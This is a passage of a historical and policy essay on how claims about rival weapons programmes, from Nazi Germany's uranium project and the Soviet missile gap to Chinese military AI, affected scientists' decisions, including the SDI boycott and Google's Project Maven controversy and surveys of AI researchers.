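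Heisenberg told this story at Farm Hall, the English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, they were "completely staggered" and at first thought the news was a bluff, according to their British listener's report in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (1945). Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* reports that they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. Their reaction suggests that they had not been afraid of losing the race.

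The recordings are better evidence than most memoirs because the speakers did not think anyone was listening. Until the British government released the transcripts in 1992, historians had to rely on what the Germans said years later, which could have been self-serving, according to The New York Review of Books. But the prisoners began to make excuses within hours, so their first shock is more reliable evidence than the explanations that followed. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker (the official's son whom Einstein had mentioned) suggested that they had failed because they did not really want to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, said he didn't believe it.

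We cannot learn from Farm Hall what German intelligence knew. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it didn't know about the American project, because somebody may have had the information and not been believed. More fear might not have produced a German bomb anyway. In the extracts in the American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts*, Horst Korsching, a younger prisoner, contrasted American cooperation with rivalry among the Germans. Germany was also short of materials, and Allied bombers were attacking its factories.

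Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, who feared a German programme that was in fact small, German scientists were complacent and dismissed the enormous Allied effort. Both reactions came from overrating German physics. Germany also had little need of fear to keep its uranium researchers in the programme, because the army had drafted them and the work kept younger men away from the front.

### Scientists who refused "Star Wars" money

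In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed "Star Wars". Its officials wanted university scientists, partly for political reasons. According to Physics Today, James Ionson, who ran its science office, claimed that academic participation would bring prestige and help the programme in Congress. The president of MIT objected that a professor's research grant did not mean the university endorsed the programme.

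In May 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against accepting SDI money. Physics Today reported that by mid-June they were circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar pledge at the University of Illinois. The faculty version, which the American Physical Society reprints, calls the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and says that researchers who took part would lend it their institutions' good name.

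The pledge had spread to more than 40 campuses by that October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed it, including majorities in 59 physics departments. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* lists the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar and Steven Weinberg among the signers.

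| Faculty | Date | Signed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, physics | September 1985 | 53 of 73 | 73% |
| Princeton, physics | October 1985 | 42 of 56 | 75% |
| Princeton, mathematics | October 1985 | 25 of 42 | 60% |
| Harvard, physics | October 1985 | – | about 33% |
| Top 20 physics departments | May 1986 | – | 57% |

The Illinois figures come from Physics Today, the Princeton figures from *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (The Press, 1985), and the share for the top 20 departments from *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (Los Angeles Times).

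Engineers were less united. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, mostly people in microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, whose skills the programme could use. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories wrote to Congress asking for a smaller programme, but did not pledge to refuse its money. They had little control over who paid for their work, and for some a pledge would have meant offering to resign.

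The signatories had both technical and political reasons. Kogut said the overriding one was the danger of nuclear war. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* quotes a letter arguing that space weapons would both threaten and invite a first strike while giving only imaginary protection. The Harvard physicist Sheldon Glashow thought the idea of a foolproof defence offended his colleagues' scientific judgement more than their morals. Others feared secrecy on campus and political use of their names.

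Few of these arguments denied that the Soviet Union was dangerous. In early 1986 Hart Research interviewed 549 physicists, chosen at random from the American Physical Society's members, for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed space weapons. The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but more of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. Many seem to have accepted the Soviet threat but rejected SDI because they doubted it would work. 83% thought that the Soviets could find effective countermeasures. Frisch and Peierls, by contrast, had expected the weapon they proposed to the British government to work. An appeal to fear of a rival has to convince scientists both that the rival is dangerous and that the proposed response would work, and physicists were well placed to judge the response.

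The poll also suggests that most physicists would not have gone as far as the boycott. Those polled favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%, while the boycott's signatories refused to do it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina wrote that he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution in pressing colleagues to turn down its money.

### What the boycott cost the programme

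In 1986 Ionson said that the pledge would have no impact, because the vast majority of signatories worked in fields that SDI did not need. He had an interest in saying so, but the number of proposals mostly supports his claim. Even with the boycott under way, universities had sent his office 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of that year, ten times as many as it could pay for. Gronlund herself conceded that there were "lots of people still willing to work on it".

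A programme in that position loses only the difference in ability between the people who refuse and those who replace them. That difference could be large if the refusers were the best in a field that mattered, but nobody seems to have measured it. The number of signatures is a poor guide, because it counts a cosmologist who would never have applied for the money the same as a laser physicist who might have given up most of his budget. Peter Meyers, an assistant professor at Princeton, told reporters that military research was where the money was, "and a huge chunk of it" was in SDI. His remark sounds more like the career worries Rotblat described than fear of Moscow.

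If the boycott pledge helped persuade Congress to cut SDI's budget, it did far more damage that way than by depriving the programme of proposals. SDI received $3.5 billion of the $5.35 billion Reagan had requested for fiscal year 1987, according to Physics Today. Its director had testified that a cut of even $1 billion would have a "major, major impact". But Congress was also trying to reduce a large budget deficit, and many members had opposed SDI before the petitions began, so the pledge explains at most part of the cut.

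### What evidence would settle the matter

The atomic cases give good reason to think that fear of a rival helped start the British and American programmes and brought in some scientists who would otherwise have refused. There is little evidence that it kept most scientists there. Many stayed after the fear had gone, partly for reasons that would have kept them at any exciting, well-funded laboratory and partly because they wanted to end the war with Japan. However, the evidence is thin. Rotblat wrote 41 years later, and Feynman and Sakharov also looked back from decades later, when they knew what the bombs had done. Someone who regrets working on a weapon may remember more fear than he felt, because fear would justify his choice better than curiosity would.

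Letters and personnel files from the time would be more useful than further memoirs. To study recruitment, historians would need to know what recruiters told each scientist about Germany, what other work he could have done, and who declined. To study retention, they could treat Groves's attempt to limit the Alsos news as a rough natural experiment. If they could establish who at Los Alamos heard the news in the winter of 1944–45, they could compare how many of those who heard it and those who didn't asked to leave, changed jobs or worked shorter hours. The two groups would differ in other ways, since senior people probably heard first, but historians could at least compare colleagues in the same division.

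Researchers could use the SDI office's files to answer a similar question about refusal. They could match the signatories against their earlier applications for military grants, and check whether proposals got worse in the departments where most people had signed. To study scientists today, an employer could run an experiment in which it advertised the same defence post with different but true descriptions of a foreign programme, and recorded who applied. If the rival later cut its programme back, the employer could tell the people it had hired about the cut, and count how many were still there a year later.

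## How accurate have claims about rival programmes been?

The physicists who feared a German bomb were right that Germany was working on uranium but wrong about how much it could achieve. They had almost nothing they could count, whereas Cold War warnings about rivals more often included numbers, which makes them easier to check. It helps to compare each claim with what people could have known at the time, as well as with what later proved true, because otherwise an honest mistake looks the same as an exaggeration.

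### The "two to three times" ratio

In the mid-1950s American officials and newspapers began to say the Soviet Union was producing "two to three times" as many scientists and engineers each year as the United States. The figure came from Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard who published a long study of Soviet professional training in 1955 and another in 1961. Alexander Korol, an émigré at MIT, published a similar study in 1957. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, Kaiser (2012) traces what happened to the number and notes that the CIA secretly funded the research centres where both men worked.

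DeWitt and Korol both thought the totals could mislead people. Soviet degrees did not match American ones, and some Soviet institutions had doubtful standards. Many students took their degrees by post while holding full-time jobs, and never entered a laboratory. Korol refused to print the Soviet and American totals side by side, to avoid "unwarranted implications", while DeWitt printed them with a long appendix on their pitfalls.

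In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) uses a simplified version of DeWitt's figures to show where the "two to three times" ratio comes from. The United States had three full-time students for every one in the Soviet Union. Adding extension and correspondence students cut the American lead to four to three. But nearly three-quarters of the Soviet students were in technical fields, compared with a quarter of the Americans. So for every four American students, one of whom was in a technical field, there were three Soviet students, about 2.25 of whom were in technical fields.

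Most of the difference in this calculation comes from correspondence students. If the shares in technical fields, three-quarters of Soviet students and a quarter of American ones, also held for full-time students alone, the two countries had equal numbers in those fields, because the United States had three times as many full-time students. By 1960 more than half of all Soviet students were part-time, and a single instructor might have 80 correspondence students, even in subjects such as organic chemistry.

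The choice of fields also misled people. The ratio came from columns for engineering, agriculture and health, which included agronomists, nurses and dentists but left out physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. When Kaiser replaces agriculture and health with science and mathematics, the Soviet advantage shrinks by a factor of ten. If "advantage" means the excess over the American total, the Soviet lead falls from 100–200% to 10–20%. Kaiser calls this basically a tie, and the figure still includes the correspondence students. In physics, which officials usually treated as the most important subject, DeWitt's own tables showed a two-to-one American lead, which later assessments confirmed.

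All of this was in published books. An official who quoted the ratio as a count of scientists was inflating the threat, whether or not he knew it. DeWitt himself may have contributed to the exaggeration. *DeWitt Discusses Russian Lead in Science*, a Harvard Crimson article about his later book, reports him as claiming "two to three times" on the basis of 190,000 Soviet graduates a year in engineering, science and applied science, against 90,000 American ones, a ratio of 2.1. The newspaper may have left out his qualifications, but Kaiser is probably a little too kind in portraying him as a careful scholar whose number others took out of context.

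### How the ratio helped to pass a law

The New York Times reported on its front page in November 1954 that Russia was overtaking the United States in training technicians. Spokesmen for the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission repeated the ratio in speeches and testimony to Congress, usually without DeWitt's warnings, which led to more news stories. The speeches and news coverage were well under way before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

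After Sputnik, leading physicists joined in. Isidor Rabi, who knew President Eisenhower from Columbia University, urged him to use the satellite as a pretext for training more scientists. According to Kaiser, notes of the meeting suggest that Rabi or some of his colleagues did not believe there was a gap in numbers to worry about. Elmer Hutchisson, director of the American Institute of Physics, told colleagues that they had an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence the public. Hans Bethe, a past president of the American Physical Society, repeated the ratio in radio talks. On one script he pencilled questions about the number's source and how anyone had calculated it, but he left the number in.

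Barbara Clowse, who wrote a history of the National Defense Education Act, concluded that its supporters had been "willing to strain the evidence to establish a new policy." Eisenhower signed the act in September 1958, less than a year after Sputnik. It provided about $1 billion for education in fields that Congress considered important for defence, including science, mathematics, engineering and the study of foreign regions. This was the first significant federal aid to education since 1862. Over its first four years the act paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships, about 1,750 a year. American universities had been awarding about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined, so Kaiser estimates the act increased the country's capacity to fund such students by 70%.

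American physics was already growing quickly before the bad statistic appeared. The number of physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, when veterans were returning to university and DeWitt had not yet published anything. Growth had levelled off by the mid-1950s, but it sped up again after Sputnik. In Britain, the number of physics doctorates grew no faster in the decade after Sputnik than the number in all subjects combined. Alarm about Soviet science seems to have produced a boom only where a government was ready to pay for one.

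### The collapse after 1971

The number of American institutions awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. The Defense Department had supported nearly all of their graduate students in some way. In the late 1960s its auditors began to question what it was getting for its money, while students protested against its presence on campus. The government ended draft deferments for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later, because it needed soldiers for Vietnam. Better relations with Moscow and a weak economy then led to cuts in defence and education spending.

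American universities awarded a record number of physics doctorates in 1971. By 1980 the number had fallen 47%, compared with 8% for all subjects. The job market had worsened even faster. Until the mid-1960s, more employers than applicants had registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service. By 1968 applicants outnumbered advertised jobs by nearly four to one, and in 1971 the service had 1,053 registered job seekers for 53 jobs. Some of these job seekers will have found work elsewhere, since not every employer used the service. But a student who started a doctorate in 1965 because physicists were scarce could have finished it when there were about 20 applicants for every advertised job.

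Kaiser compares the episode to a speculative bubble, in which excitement raises a price and the rising price creates more excitement. He doesn't accuse the physicists of anything improper, since lobbying for their profession was part of their job, and he doesn't think money for education was a bad thing. A false number may even have led to a good law, as a defender of the 1958 act could argue. But Congress had justified the expansion by citing a shortage relative to the Soviet Union, so it had little reason to keep paying once it worried less about the Soviet Union, even though the students would still have careers ahead of them.

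### The missile gap

Library sources could have corrected the manpower claim, but the missile gap was harder to check because American analysts lacked the information they needed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The analysts then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy, and when.

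Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence official, reviewed their record in 1968 and wrote that the estimates of the late 1950s "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. The 1957 and 1960 figures below come from his review, which is part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The later figures come from estimates that the State Department has since published.

| Date of estimate | What analysts estimated |
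|---|---|
| December 1957 | The Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | It would probably have 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | It had 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | It had 10–25 launchers |
| October 1963 | It had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex |

Analysts changed their wording as well as their numbers. In 1957 they described what the Soviet Union could do, and in 1960 what it probably would do. A newspaper reader who saw only a leaked figure would have missed the change in wording.

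The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests, from radar, intercepted signals and photographs of the test range, but almost none about deployment. In a briefing note in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who led the drafting of national estimates, was confident about the missile's range and performance but called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt he had no choice because the missile was so dangerous and the Pentagon needed figures for its planning.

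So the analysts reasoned from what they would have done in Moscow's place. The Soviet Union had stopped building up its long-range bombers, presumably to concentrate on missiles, and ICBMs offered it a way to catch up with American strategic forces. Khrushchev said in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. The analysts could not see most of the areas where the Soviet Union might deploy them, so they decided that finding no missiles did not mean there were none. This was sensible, but it meant they were unlikely to find anything that could lower their estimate.

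The first Soviet ICBM worked well in tests but was impractical to deploy in large numbers, because it was huge and each site needed enormous support facilities. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile. Khrushchev's bluffing helped his opponents in Washington argue for a larger American force. Joan Bird and John Bird, two former CIA analysts, write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the United States began or speeded up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. They also write that the missile gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

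Interests affected both the high and the low estimates of Soviet missile numbers. In 1960, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the Army and Navy about 50, and the CIA something in between. The Air Force operated American bombers and ICBMs, so it stood to gain most from a high estimate. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so a low estimate suited them. Their figure was closer to the truth but still far too high. It should not have carried more weight merely because it was less alarming.

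### What happened when analysts could count

In August 1960 an American satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy-plane flights. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported the following spring that Khrushchev's claims were a bluff. By September 1961 analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. Air Force intelligence held out for about 50. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lists among the Air Force's reasons the largely circular argument that a country with such an aggressive foreign policy probably had a substantial missile force.

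The documents behind the missile gap, which is usually cited as a case of exaggeration, also contain accurate forecasts and some that were too low. In September 1961 most of the agencies expected 75–125 operational Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected about 250. In October 1963 analysts counted 105–120, plus about 15 at the test range. Once analysts could see the sites under construction, they forecast the size of the force nearly two years ahead with reasonable accuracy.

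US analysts also had a sound estimate of the missiles aimed mainly at Europe. New evidence in 1961 supported their figure of 250–300 medium-range launchers, although it discredited their ICBM figure. The threat to Europe was real, and they underestimated its growth. They expected the combined force of medium- and intermediate-range launchers to level off at 350–450, but by October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

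In 1963 the analysts thought that Moscow was not trying to match the United States in numbers, and forecast that it would have 400–700 ICBM launchers in mid-1969. It had around 1,000 by then. Their earlier estimates had been too high, and after learning that Soviet leaders had been more restrained than they feared, the analysts seem to have expected the restraint to continue.

### Japan's thinking computers and the Pentagon's reply

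The next important warning about a rival in computing was about Japan, an American ally. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. The computers were meant to run logical inferences on many processors at once. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take over the computer industry and with it much of America's economic power.

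Feigenbaum and McCorduck had some grounds for concern. Japanese companies had recently captured much of the world market for the newest memory chips, and the ministry had announced its plans. But nobody knew how to make computers understand ordinary speech or reason with common sense, so Feigenbaum and McCorduck could not show that ten years and a generous budget would produce what the ministry wanted. Feigenbaum had also helped to found companies that sold expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, so he had a financial interest in American spending on that kind of AI.

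In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, published its plan for a Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised to demonstrate a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Supporters in Washington cited the Japanese project as a reason to fund the initiative. DARPA's managers also had their own reasons, as they had long wanted to bring together research on chips, parallel computers and AI. The Japanese project was civilian, so fear of commercial competition helped fund military AI.

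Neither programme produced machines nearly as intelligent as advertised. The Japanese team built working parallel computers, but by the time it finished, ordinary commercial machines had improved so much that few people wanted specialised ones. The ministry gave the software away in 1992. DARPA's experimental vehicle followed roads slowly in good conditions. The agency dropped or scaled back several of its original goals, but its money supported useful work on parallel computing and speech recognition. Japan spent roughly $400 million and DARPA, in response, about $1 billion over a decade.

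Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project rested on a different mistake from the overestimate of Soviet missiles. Analysts knew that the Soviet ICBM flew, but were wrong about how many the Soviet Union would build. The people who feared the Fifth Generation assumed that Japan would achieve its published goals. The project was not secret, so better spying would not have helped. They needed to judge better whether anyone could achieve those goals.

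### The threat that was worse than the warnings

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people.

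Western governments had suspected a violation of the treaty since at least 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials thought that a military laboratory had leaked spores. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and a factory that can make vaccines looks much like one that can make weapons, so outsiders had little chance of settling the matter. American officials said publicly in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but they did not know how large it was or how much of it operated under Biopreparat's civilian cover.

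Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a Soviet biological weapons programme far larger than Western intelligence had thought. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. The people who had sounded most alarmed were closer to the truth than those who had called for calm, though they too had underestimated the programme.

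American claims about Soviet biological weapons were not always accurate. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins, which became known as "yellow rain", in Laos and Cambodia. Scientists who examined the samples found that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings, and most specialists now doubt the accusation. In the same decade, the American government missed most of a real biological weapons programme in Russia. Deciding whether Washington was generally trustworthy about Moscow would not have been enough to judge both cases correctly.

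Soviet recruits to the biological weapons programme also heard that they faced a foreign threat. Alibek recalled his superiors telling him that the Americans were cheating on the treaty and had kept their own weapons programme. He believed them, and considered the weapons his country had promised not to build a necessary defence until late 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found that the work had stopped. He left his post soon afterwards.

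Soviet scientists had reason to be suspicious. The United States had run a large biological weapons programme until 1969, and the Soviet government was itself showing how easily a country could break the treaty. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has also argued that the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. If he is right, the United States helped to spread the false claim that Soviet officials then used on their own staff. That claim helped to sustain the Soviet programme, one of the most dangerous weapons programmes of the century.

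### China's military AI

People who warn about Chinese AI often combine three claims: that China's armed forces are using AI effectively, that Chinese companies have models close to the best American ones, and that the Chinese state is making an all-out effort to build AGI. Each claim needs its own evidence, because evidence for one often only weakly supports another.

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, including types apparently designed to fly beside crewed fighters, and very large underwater drones. This was reasonable evidence that China was investing heavily in such weapons and might be ahead of the United States in some designs. But the parade could not show how many of the drones were in service, whether they could find and attack a target without an operator, or how well they would work if an enemy jammed their radio links. The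 Soviet ICBM tests were stronger evidence, because American analysts had tracked those missiles in flight.

The Long Term Strategy Group's estimate of Chinese equipment spending does not fill the gap, because it covers ships, aircraft and ammunition as well as anything that uses AI. The Chinese military studies that The New York Times reviewed describe fears of a first strike guided by American AI, and they do not read like the work of people who think they are winning. But Chinese officers may exaggerate the American threat to get money, just as the US Air Force exaggerated the Soviet one.

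China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no battlefield record to judge them by. Public evidence supports the claim that China is building military AI on a large scale, but not the general claim that it is ahead. Anyone planning the defence of Taiwan has to take the scale of that work seriously. A useful estimate would specify the weapon, how many units had it, and what it could do without human help.

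### Chinese frontier models

The claim about models is much easier to check, because anyone can test a model that a company has released, and Chinese companies let people download many of theirs. The gap of six or seven months that ChinaTalk estimated is small enough to justify saying "China is close behind", but the estimate is uncertain. Companies in both countries may have stronger models that they have not released, and developers can tune their models to do well on popular tests. The gap in test scores can also shrink while the gap in time stays the same, for example because both countries' models are approaching the maximum score. People who measure the gap in percentage points may therefore disagree about the trend with people who measure it in months, without either being wrong.

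Even accurate measurements of AI models are weak evidence about weapons. DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model, but that did not show that the Chinese navy could use R1 to sink a ship. People who cite model rankings as proof of military danger are substituting one measure for another, as others did when they were worried about Soviet physicists but counted dentists.

### A Chinese state drive for AGI

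There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. Its 2017 plan set a broad goal for the industry, which was to lead the world in AI innovation. In August 2025 the State Council issued an "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through factories, public services and everyday devices. The target is for AI agents and devices to be in use across more than 70% of the economy's key areas by 2027. A government could pursue that goal without trying to build AGI.

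Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, want to build AGI, and the state helps them by supporting chip-making and research. Their ambitions and government money could together produce something close to a national AGI programme, even if Beijing never announced one. Dismissing that possibility would be as careless as asserting it because of a remark like "I've heard things".

Biopreparat is a reason not to rely on Chinese leaders' statements that AI should stay under human control, since the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons while it was building them. But if present methods continue, an AGI programme would be harder to hide inside an ordinary laboratory, because it would need enormous numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and would probably take leading researchers away from their companies. Flyorov inferred that the Americans had a bomb project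 because physicists had stopped publishing, whereas Chinese companies were still publishing research and giving away models in 2026. That makes it less likely that a secret effort has taken most of China's best researchers, although a smaller one could exist alongside the open work.

An honest warning about AGI would say that China has the talent to attempt it and may decide to, that some companies are already trying, and that no public evidence shows a state-run crash programme. Officials with access to secret intelligence may know more. But scientists who are urged to change careers because of such a programme can fairly ask how confident the intelligence agencies are that it exists, and whether any agency disagrees.

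### Signs of a sound claim

In these cases, the best sign of an accurate claim was that people had counted the thing they feared. Analysts' estimates improved as soon as satellites let them count missile sites. Test flights, enrolment totals and ten-year plans were only indirect evidence of the danger, and most of the error came from the assumptions used to connect them to it. A reader who sees a claim about an AI gap can ask what was counted and what would have to be true for that count to matter in a war.

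It also helped to be able to trace a number to its source and to keep its qualifications. Bethe could have checked the graduate ratio in DeWitt's book. If nobody who repeats a figure can say who calculated it, the figure may still be right, but repeating it adds no evidence.

Good estimators also stated the limits of their evidence. Kent separated firm evidence on testing from weak evidence on deployment, and the analysts of September 1961 stated how much of the likely territory they had covered. These limits matter most when someone argues from the absence of evidence. The failure to find missile sites became strong evidence only after satellites had photographed the parts of the Soviet Union where missiles were likely to be. Inspectors never had comparable access to Biopreparat, so the lack of proof was never reassuring.

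Willingness to revise a claim is another sign that it is reliable. When better evidence arrived, most American agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs within about three months. A claim that people maintain through both good and bad news about a rival may not depend on evidence about that rival. A speaker's self-interest or alarmist tone was a less reliable guide, because such speakers were sometimes right.

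These cases are not a random sample. Historians wrote about the manpower gap and the missile gap because the errors were large and had expensive consequences, and they seldom write books about accurate estimates. The sample is also biased the other way, because it leaves out programmes that stayed hidden. Outsiders learned the scale of Biopreparat largely because a few insiders defected and the Soviet government fell. These examples therefore cannot show what share of warnings are inflated. Anyone who discounted every warning about Moscow because of the missile gap would have been wrong about Soviet work on plague and smallpox weapons.

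## How AI researchers have responded to calls for military work

All AI researchers can decide whether to help the Pentagon respond to what the Chinese armed forces are building, though few can check what that is. In 2018, enough Google employees objected to such work to end a contract. By 2025, Google had dropped its promise not to build weapons, and several other American AI companies were selling to the armed forces. It is hard to tell whether researchers changed their minds between 2018 and 2025, because the main surveys of them included almost no questions about what a rival was doing.

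### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could find and classify objects in drone footage. Google took an 18-month contract to work on it, according to the CSET survey report *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020).

By early April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from a Pentagon AI project, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* records that signatures later passed 4,000 and that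 a dozen people quit. Google's parent company then had about 85,000 employees, so roughly one in twenty signed.

The letter's signatories argued that Google could not pass moral responsibility for its technology to others, and that the contract would damage its brand and its ability to hire. They did not discuss whether China or Russia was dangerous. Google replied that it was only supplying open-source software. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) points out that the military could therefore keep using the software even if Google took no money and gave no help.

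In June, Google said it would let the contract expire and published principles for AI. It promised not to pursue projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance (Kelleher 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). The Arms Control Association saw the episode as evidence that Google's staff could influence the company's priorities, but doubted that the principles would keep it out of similar projects.

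Project Maven continued without Google, and Palantir became one of its main contractors. The Pentagon also kept buying from other large technology companies. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, gives an estimate of $53 billion for the Pentagon's contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. As with the boycott of SDI money in the 1980s, the Pentagon could find other people to do the work.

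On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge, Google removed the list of AI uses it would not pursue. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They used the race narrative to justify dropping a promise that employees had won without discussing a rival.

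That does not show that fear of China changed Google's policy. OpenAI and Meta had already opened their models to military users in 2024, so Google also risked losing business to American competitors. Google's employees also had less power by then. In 2018 the company had given way to them over a contract that was reportedly worth only about $9 million to it at first. In April 2024 it dismissed 28 people after sit-in protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and more in the following days.

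### What researchers told the surveys

Petitions include only the people who object. To find out what other researchers thought, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people whose papers had been accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences. Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed people with AI skills at American companies for CSET. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, surveyed software engineers, and CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the RAND and CSET results.

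| Survey | Dates | Who was asked | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, worldwide | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | AI professionals in six American metropolitan areas | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | Engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments | 1,178 | 1.1% |

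The percentages below are rough because these response rates are so low. About 99 of every 100 engineers RAND approached did not answer, and those who did may have felt more strongly about the subject. Aiken and colleagues left any mention of defence out of some invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. That is mildly reassuring, but it cannot show that the people who did not answer held the same views. CSET's later comparison gives 164 answers and a response rate of 1.4% for the same survey, which does not match the original report.

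The Pentagon's AI centre and its Office of Net Assessment paid for the RAND survey, according to a data plan titled *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*. The Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon programme for social science, helped fund the survey of conference authors.

Researchers' answers depended heavily on what the software would do. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country working on three military uses, and asked each respondent about two of the three. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, defined as systems that can pick targets and shoot without further help once a person has switched them on. Twenty percent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on software for military storage and transport. Fifty-nine percent supported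 Google's decision to leave Project Maven, and 9% opposed it.

Aiken and colleagues found less hostility when they asked about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department. Of those surveyed, 38% felt positive about it, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. CSET reports that only 7% felt extremely negative. The two surveys' findings are compatible, because "a Defense Department project" could mean weather forecasting, and many people who would accept that work might refuse to build a weapon.

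An experiment in the CSET survey supports this reading. Aiken and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of five descriptions of a contract their employer might bid for. Among those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% said they would be willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of those who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Between 19 and 27 people read each description, and the 42% represents just eight people, but the overall difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

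People may also overstate what they would do, since saying they might threaten to resign does not commit them to anything. In the survey of conference authors, 31% of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation began to develop them. At Google, about a dozen people left over Maven. The comparison is imperfect, because Maven analysed images rather than firing weapons, and Google gave way before most employees had to choose.

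### What the surveys asked about rivals

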